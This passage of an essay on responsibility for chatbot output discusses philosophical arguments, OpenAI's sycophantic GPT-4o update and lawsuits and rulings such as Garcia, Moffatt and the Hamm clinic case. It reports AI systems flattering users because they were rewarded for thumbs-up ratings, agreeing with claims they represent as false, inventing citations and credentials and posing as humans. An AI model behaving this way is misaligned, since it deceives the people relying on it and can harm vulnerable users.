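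The title refers to the random element in choosing words. Keshet argues that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action, even though a model that could have continued a sentence with "east" or "west" may seem to have chosen between them. This is convincing, since a person who decided everything by rolling dice wouldn't be more responsible for their actions as a result. But it only rebuts a weak argument that machines can be responsible. His own case that they can't be depends on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model, which he supports mainly by describing how it learns statistical patterns and produces text.

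List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks a description of the mechanism can't settle such questions. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that each human cell is a "mindless mechanism". If a person made of such cells can have free will, being made of simple parts doesn't rule it out for a machine. List proposes three conditions for free will:

- The system acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
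- It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult signing a contract meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. List would judge whether an AI system meets them by asking whether treating it as this sort of agent explains its behaviour well. If it does, that is evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

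Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicts much of a capable model's answers and bets, which gives some support to the first condition. Keshet would answer that predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs mean anything to it. Keshet and List disagree about what such experiments can show, so no experiment of this kind is likely to settle the matter.

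They can still agree about the refund rule. If the model had no settled estimate of the rule, no belief about it made the difference to what the model said. The invention then fails List's third condition, so even his account gives no reason to blame the model for it. Sycophantic agreement comes closer to meeting that condition, since models sometimes represent a statement as false and agree with it anyway. But free will is at most one requirement for moral responsibility, and a system could meet all three of List's conditions without understanding why it is wrong to mislead people.

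List (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions, as companies do. However, a company can pay compensation out of its own funds and dismiss a careless manager, whereas a chatbot normally owns nothing. Goetze likens blaming a computer to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. He thinks retraining a model that misbehaves is more like retraining a dangerous dog than holding someone responsible.

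List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or somebody had agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first option demands too much of current technology. It adds that an agreement can fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group that signs it responsible.

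Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with the designers, deployers, users and institutions, but his argument shows at most that the model isn't responsible. Matthias would accept that and still argue that the people may not be responsible either. Holding a particular person responsible requires a further reason, such as negligence or entanglement.

### Blame for bad output, credit for good

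If the chatbot had given the lawyer real precedents and they had won the case, he would not deserve much praise for finding them, but he does deserve blame for filing invented ones. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), explain this by the different standards for blame and credit. Recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, even if the person put no effort into the result and meant no harm, whereas credit normally requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Generative AI removes much of the effort of producing a text, but its users still have a duty to be careful with what it produces.

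They worry that this will lead to "achievement gaps" at work. People who used to write reports may end up supervising a system that writes them, and take the blame for its mistakes without being able to claim credit for its successes. They want academic authors to disclose how they used a language model, so that others can judge how much credit each author deserves. They disclosed that they had themselves used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document before drafting their article.

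The asymmetry is real but probably smaller than it seems. A lawyer who reads every case the chatbot suggests, rejects the irrelevant ones and builds an argument from the rest deserves credit for that skill and effort. The careless lawyer would have deserved little credit even if the citations had been genuine.

Goetze says that if a system's makers are responsible for the good it does, they are also responsible for the harm, and vice versa. This seems to contradict Porsdam Mann and colleagues, but the two views are compatible because Porsdam Mann and colleagues are asking how much praise or blame a user has earned, not whether the makers are responsible at all. Goetze compares developers whose systems do good to the proud parents of exemplary children, who are entitled to some credit. A company that claims this credit when its chatbot gives good advice can't consistently deny any responsibility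 for the bad advice.

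## What developers answer for

Developers can be responsible for a harmful answer even if they did not foresee its wording. They may have made a poor design choice, ignored a risk they knew about, or encouraged the public to trust the product too much.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and the decision to launch.

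OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

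A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6), even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

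OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

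The user trial was a poor check on this problem. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for getting a thumbs up. A model that had learned to flatter people could therefore do well in the trial by flattering them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

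OpenAI's staff chose to reward thumbs up and chose how much weight to give them, though they didn't intend to make the model flatter users. It is less clear how much they knew. Preferring measured results to a few testers' vague impressions is often sensible. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

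After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Other developers now measure sycophancy too. Willison quotes figures Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

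A company that publishes such figures can't deny knowing about the risk. If companies were liable only for risks they knew about, they would have a reason not to measure them. Negligence law avoids this problem because a company can also be liable for risks it should have known about.

### Promises of safety and reliability

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

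The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", when it had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They say OpenAI maintained a false appearance of safety through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app.

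People at the company made these claims, so blaming someone for them isn't difficult in the way it is for a sentence that no person wrote. Even the traditional definition of deception can apply if they didn't believe what they said. US consumer protection law often requires less, because a misleading claim can violate it even if no one intended to mislead. In this respect the law is close to Simon's view of deception.

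The suits still face difficulties. Courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery", sales talk that no sensible customer takes as a promise. "Reliable" may count as puffery, while "safe for a 13-year-old" is more specific. Breaking a pledge also doesn't prove that the company made it dishonestly. And ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, so the parties will probably argue about the overall impression OpenAI gave.

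A developer can also mislead people with accurate figures. Kelly and colleagues found that a model that is right 97 per cent of the time on one attempt may be much less consistent over many. Advertising only the single-attempt figure would be a kind of paltering.

The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI has described the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update as an accident, so the states will need other evidence that it was deliberate.

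### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, especially ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In its *Order* (2025), issued that May, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The court therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

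Part of Garcia's case relied on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault. This appeals to people worried about responsibility gaps, but it applies only to products. The legal text that Florida follows gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. One court rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

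Software can still be a product in some respects. A Florida court had allowed a product liability claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver, who argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court in *Garcia* likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, didn't let them exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

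The distinction between design and content works well for the missing age check but less well for mannerisms, which consist of words. Most of what a developer does to a language model shows up only in what the model writes, as sycophancy does. It might be better to ask whether a fault appears across many conversations. A tendency to endorse delusions would then count as design, and a single odd sentence as content.

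The court also decided several other points:

| Issue | What Garcia alleged | Decision at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The defendants knew the app carried risks | Claim allowed: they created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers | Claim allowed |
| Deceptive practices | Characters insisted they were real people, and some posed as therapists | Claim allowed over the human-like design, but she hadn't specifically alleged that her son believed the therapists were licensed |
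| Google's part | Google contributed technology and knew it was dangerous | Claims allowed against Google as a maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Claim dismissed |

The claim that Google aided Character Technologies depended on Google having actual knowledge of wrongdoing. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA, an earlier model by Character's founders, on safety and fairness grounds while they still worked at Google. She also alleged that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to what such models write. If so, people at Google had described misplaced trust in chatbots before Character.AI existed.

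Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, before any verdict, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

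### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the whole case. According to AEI, a think tank, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, a clever argument because it doesn't require a chatbot to have rights.

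The court accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. It noted that a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law that set the minimum age for buying weak beer at 18 for women and 21 for men. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

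The judge drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful, has any human chosen to exclude a point of view? The dispute over whether deception requires an intention also depends on whether anyone meant anything by the output.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free speech organisation, calls its First Amendment analysis cursory. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by some of Garcia's lawyers, declared that the outputs are not protected speech, but this overstates the ruling, which left the question open. The court later refused to allow an early appeal, and the settlement then ended the case.

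The critics have a strong point. If chatbot output isn't speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor without raising a First Amendment problem. Readers have an interest in such criticism whether or not a person wrote it. But speech can be protected without being exempt from every kind of liability. A patient can sue over a doctor's advice, for example, even though it consists of words. A court could protect people's access to chatbot answers and still hold a developer liable for failing to check ages.

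Developers' arguments about free speech can also conflict with their arguments about fault. When a company stresses that its people chose what the model would express, it strengthens its free speech claim but also the plaintiff's claim about the model's design.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars civil claims against online services for publishing content that someone else provided. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that AI companies may invoke it and that plaintiffs try to avoid it by suing over design features instead of content.

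The defence seems weak for most chatbot answers, because the chatbot composes them. Simon distinguished chatbots from search engines for the same reason. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry would fall outside Section 230. A company would have a better case if its chatbot merely quoted a false statement from someone else's website.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

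In February 2026, the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco (2026), granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, which are now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. By 1 December there were 33 lawsuits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

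In their original petition, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and designed it in ways that fostered psychological dependency. They pointed to its memory for intimate details, its human-like empathy, its heightened sycophancy and its insistence on continuing conversations. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

National Law Review reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service". If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the families lose their strict liability claims but can still argue negligence. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which would make its internal warnings and test results more important.

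Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. But OpenAI's flattering update to the model lasted only a few days, and Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known case, died about two weeks before its release. His parents therefore have to criticise GPT-4o's design more generally. The episode is more useful against OpenAI in later cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiles the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who used ChatGPT and died in April 2026, a year after the company promised better checks.

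OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

Both points are relevant, but neither settles the question. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still make things worse in its other replies. It can also further harm someone who was already vulnerable, and US law generally doesn't excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually easy to injure. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot contributed substantially to the harm.

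General statistics may not be enough to show that a chatbot caused a particular person's delusions. Suppose 10 in every million users would suffer a severe delusional episode anyway, and 15 do with a flattering model. The flattery accounts for 5 of the 15, so the chance that it caused any particular episode is a third. A plaintiff with no other evidence would fail to show that flattery was more likely than not the cause, even though it had harmed five people in every million. Transcripts can help because they show what the chatbot said and how the person responded, but PUPPET's results suggest that it is hard to tell from a transcript how much someone's beliefs changed.

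Plaintiffs who claim a design is defective often have to propose a safer one that was feasible. National Law Review suggests this may be hard to do for language models. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers have no precise idea why a model chooses certain words over others.

The GPT-4o update suggests a way around that difficulty. OpenAI already had a design that flattered users less, the previous version, and could restore it in a day without understanding how the new version produced any particular sentence. Plaintiffs could give two versions the same conversation many times and compare how often each endorses a delusion. They would still have to show that the safer version would probably have prevented the harm to this user, and the developer could reply that the safer version was worse in other ways.

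California law also gives the plaintiffs some help. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If ChatGPT counts as a product, this rule puts part of the burden of explaining an opaque model on the company that built it.

Other suits concern people who never used the chatbot. Relatives of people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. One widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. It is harder to argue that OpenAI should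 have foreseen one user's crime than that it should have known its model tended to flatter people.

### Medical advice

Two suits from 2026 concern health advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health struggles.

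Causation may be easier to establish in the pastor's case than in the suicide cases. Doctors can estimate whether earlier treatment would have prevented an embolism, though the pastor would still have to show that a different answer from the chatbot would have led him to seek it. If the advice was as he describes, his trust was misplaced, but a false reassurance can be hard for a patient to check.

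The complaint about unlicensed advice rests on licensing rules, which limit who may practise medicine, so somebody can break them while giving good advice. If courts applied these rules strictly to chatbots, developers might make the chatbots decline most medical questions. That would prevent some harmful errors, but it would also deprive people of correct warnings, and many of them have no doctor they can easily ask. A narrower rule would stop chatbots from posing as professionals. California has had such a law since January 2026. It forbids AI systems to imply that their health advice comes from a licensed person.

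### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

Lawsuits usually follow harm, but some laws impose duties on developers beforehand. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers (roughly, developers) to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. A deal reached by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU in May 2026 gave providers of generative systems already on the market in August until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

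These duties would do little for the users in the four cases. The lawyer and the user with the delusion knew they were using a chatbot, and the companion's user probably did too. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it. The customer could have learned that he was talking to software and still expected it to give the airline's fares correctly. Article 50 mainly addresses false beliefs about who is answering, which is only one of Simon's four kinds of deception. Unlike the ban on manipulation in Article 5, it applies whether or not the system affects the user's decisions.

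California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, goes further for a narrower group of products. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not to ordinary customer service bots. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users to crisis services.

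When a company knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires the companion to remind them, at least every three hours in a long conversation, to take a break and that it isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They must prove that the company broke the law's rules, but not that the companion was a defective product. The law doesn't ban a companion from pleading with someone who says goodbye, so a company could give the required reminders and still design a companion that makes a teenager feel cruel for leaving.

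Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make a broader proposal in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They worry about "careless speech", meaning answers that are plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be minor, but in their view they can add up and damage science, education and the shared knowledge that a democracy needs. Lawsuits are poorly suited to this damage because no single person suffers much of it.

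They examine European law and find only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply to particular sectors. They therefore propose a general duty for companies that provide language models, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. They also draw on a German case in which Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions even though software produced the words. This duty would require companies to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

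The duty would require somebody to decide what is true. That is easy for a court citation but not for a disputed question of history or diet, and a government could abuse the power. Wachter and her colleagues hope that open processes would prevent a company or an official from deciding alone, though these processes can also be wrong or exclude unpopular views. In the United States, the duty would also face a First Amendment challenge if courts treat chatbot output as speech.

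A second objection is that no developer can guarantee true answers to every question, but a duty to take reasonable steps wouldn't require that. Developers could, for example, adopt Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise mistakes in tests, as long as their models didn't end up declining nearly every question.

A duty of truth would also miss some harms. The companion's plea and flattering advice about a quarrel may contain no false statements. The duty fits the invented court cases best, because anyone can check whether a decision exists and a developer can connect its model to a database of decisions. It fits the fare rule less well, since the developer may have no access to the airline's current rules.

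### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether such software is a product. Under the directive, calling ChatGPT a service would not be enough to avoid liability. A developer can also be liable when another company builds its model into a product and a defect in the model makes that product defective. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

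A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because that can be very hard with complex software, the directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and then presume some of what is missing:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
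- It presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a man develops a psychosis after a chatbot has endorsed his delusion for weeks. He could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its sycophancy tests. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. If the tests showed that the model often endorsed delusions, he wouldn't have to explain which part of the network was responsible, but he would still need evidence that the chatbot probably contributed to his illness.

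The developer may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence would be difficult to use for sycophancy, which researchers had described well before the GPT-4o update. Countries may also disallow the defence in some circumstances.

Wrong information is a harder case because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

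A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong medical advice is no different. The patient could reply that he is suing over software that tends to produce dangerous advice, not over one piece of information. This argument is close to the distinction between app and ideas in *Garcia*. European courts will have to decide how far to accept it. The patient seems to have the better argument where the same fault recurs, because a newspaper column doesn't generate new mistakes for each reader.

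The directive also limits the losses people can claim for. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the data was used even partly for professional purposes. The user with the delusion might therefore have a claim if he became ill. The companion's user would have no claim for a lost evening or a feeling of guilt, but might have one if the relationship led to a recognised illness such as depression.

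The new rules don't cover purely financial losses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim for a wider range of harm where somebody was at fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. The airline's customer lost only money, so he couldn't claim against the model's developer under the new rules even if he proved the model was defective. He would have to claim under national law, most naturally against the airline.

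## What deployers answer for

A customer who has lost only money because of a chatbot's false statement will usually turn to the deployer. The deployer can be responsible even though nobody there wrote the statement, because it chose the system and put its own name on it. It knows its refund rules, which the developer may never have seen, so it is best placed to test the chatbot on them. It also saves on staff whenever the chatbot handles a question.

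The deployer's name probably matters most to the customer, who believes an airline's chatbot about fares because it is the airline's. Profit is a weaker reason to hold a deployer responsible, since a charity with a free advice chatbot would seem to owe its users the same care. But a business can spread the cost of errors that nobody could have prevented. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions and, despite reasonable checks, gets 500 wrong, each costing a customer $650. The airline could cover the $325,000 total with $3.25 per question, whereas each affected customer would otherwise lose the full $650.

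### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about these fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, using a refund form, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it would not consider requests after travel was complete.

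Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and later a return ticket for $845.38, then asked for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

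Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The separate-entity argument is partly Rivers's reconstruction, but Air Canada's own argument was no stronger, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers at work.

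Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false or misleading information without taking reasonable care. A claimant has to prove five things.

| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | Air Canada was providing a service to Moffatt as a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
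| It made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The last finding also bears on Moffatt's autonomy. The refund was a deal-breaker, so the false answer did undermine the choice to fly.

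The finding of negligence has the least support. Rivers didn't discuss how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. He mainly answered the airline's point that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites tell customers. That fits the result in *Moffatt*, but Air Canada didn't seriously contest negligence, and an airline with evidence of careful testing still could.

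Rivers calculated the loss by subtracting what two bereavement fares would have cost, $979.48 with taxes and charges, from the $1,630.36 he said Moffatt had paid for the two tickets. He awarded the difference of $650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The two ticket prices actually add up to $1,640.36, so the damages seem to be $10 too low.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company can use such terms to avoid liability for its chatbot's answers.

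### How far other courts and regulators agree

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

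The decision also doesn't establish that the chatbot was a generative system. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may well have written the misleading reply in advance, in which case there was no responsibility gap.

A German court has since ruled on a chatbot that did make up its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave judgment against the cosmetic clinic Aesthetify on 12 May 2026, and the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. The chatbot had described the clinic's two directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed any specialist training. In reply to two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

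The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it using only accurate text from the clinic, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The judges rejected all three defences. The clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could set limits on its answers. After the complaint, the clinic stopped the false claims by adding an instruction and a filter on the German word for "specialist". The judges took this as proof that it had enough control. They also thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

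In this unfair competition case, the court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims rather than to compensate a patient. It could therefore rule against the clinic without finding negligence, though it added that the clinic should have foreseen the problem. It left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, as may happen with sycophancy. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

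In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

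China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and promised the user ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The user sued the company that developed and ran the chatbot. The court dismissed the claim because, as Sixth Tone reports, the AI had no legal status to make binding promises and the company hadn't authorised it to make any on its behalf.

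Rivers also declined to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but concluded that the airline had to pay. A difference between the chatbots' answers helps reconcile the two results. Air Canada's chatbot was telling a customer the airline's own rules, while the Chinese one was answering a general question about a university its deployer did not run.

### A checklist for deployers

These rulings and the British guidance suggest five things that a customer or a court could reasonably expect of a deployer:

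1. Test the chatbot on the company's own rules before launch, and again whenever the rules or the model change.
2. Show the relevant rule beside the answer, in the company's own wording.
3. Hand the conversation to a person if the chatbot can't find a rule that supports its answer, or if a mistake would be costly.
4. Keep a log of conversations, including which version of the model and the rules the chatbot was using.
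5. Correct errors quickly, and find other customers who received the same wrong answer.

Testing has to be fairly extensive to be useful. If a chatbot answers 300 typical questions without a mistake, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. (A chatbot with a 1 per cent error rate would still pass about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.) The chatbot could therefore still give nearly 1,000 wrong answers to 100,000 questions, so tests should concentrate on subjects where mistakes do the most damage. The judges in Hamm thought it obvious that people considering cosmetic surgery would ask about the doctors' qualifications.

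Moffatt had a link to the correct source and was still misled, so a link alone isn't enough. It may even make a wrong answer more convincing, as supporting sources did for the physicians in the experiment on false reliance. If the airline had shown its actual rule under the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could have seen the contradiction without leaving the conversation.

Speaking to a person didn't help Moffatt either, since the employee on the phone seems to have discussed only the price. An employee who takes over from a chatbot should be able to read the conversation. Logs make that possible and also help customers who didn't take a screenshot. The Competition and Markets Authority wants someone with suitable experience to review conversations regularly, which would catch some errors before anyone complains.

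Nearly three months after the first refund request, an Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint. The court then used the clinic's repair as evidence that it could have prevented the error. That reasoning could discourage companies from fixing problems, which is one reason American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence. Quick fixes can also block correct answers. For example, a filter on the word "specialist" may stop a chatbot from naming doctors who really are specialists.

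A deployer can follow all five items on the checklist and its system will still give some wrong answers. Following the checklist would be a good defence in a negligence case, but under the approach in Hamm it would only reduce the number of errors the company has to answer for.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A consulting firm can read its report before delivering it, unlike an airline, which can't read every reply before a customer does. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. According to CFO Dive, the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that didn't exist.

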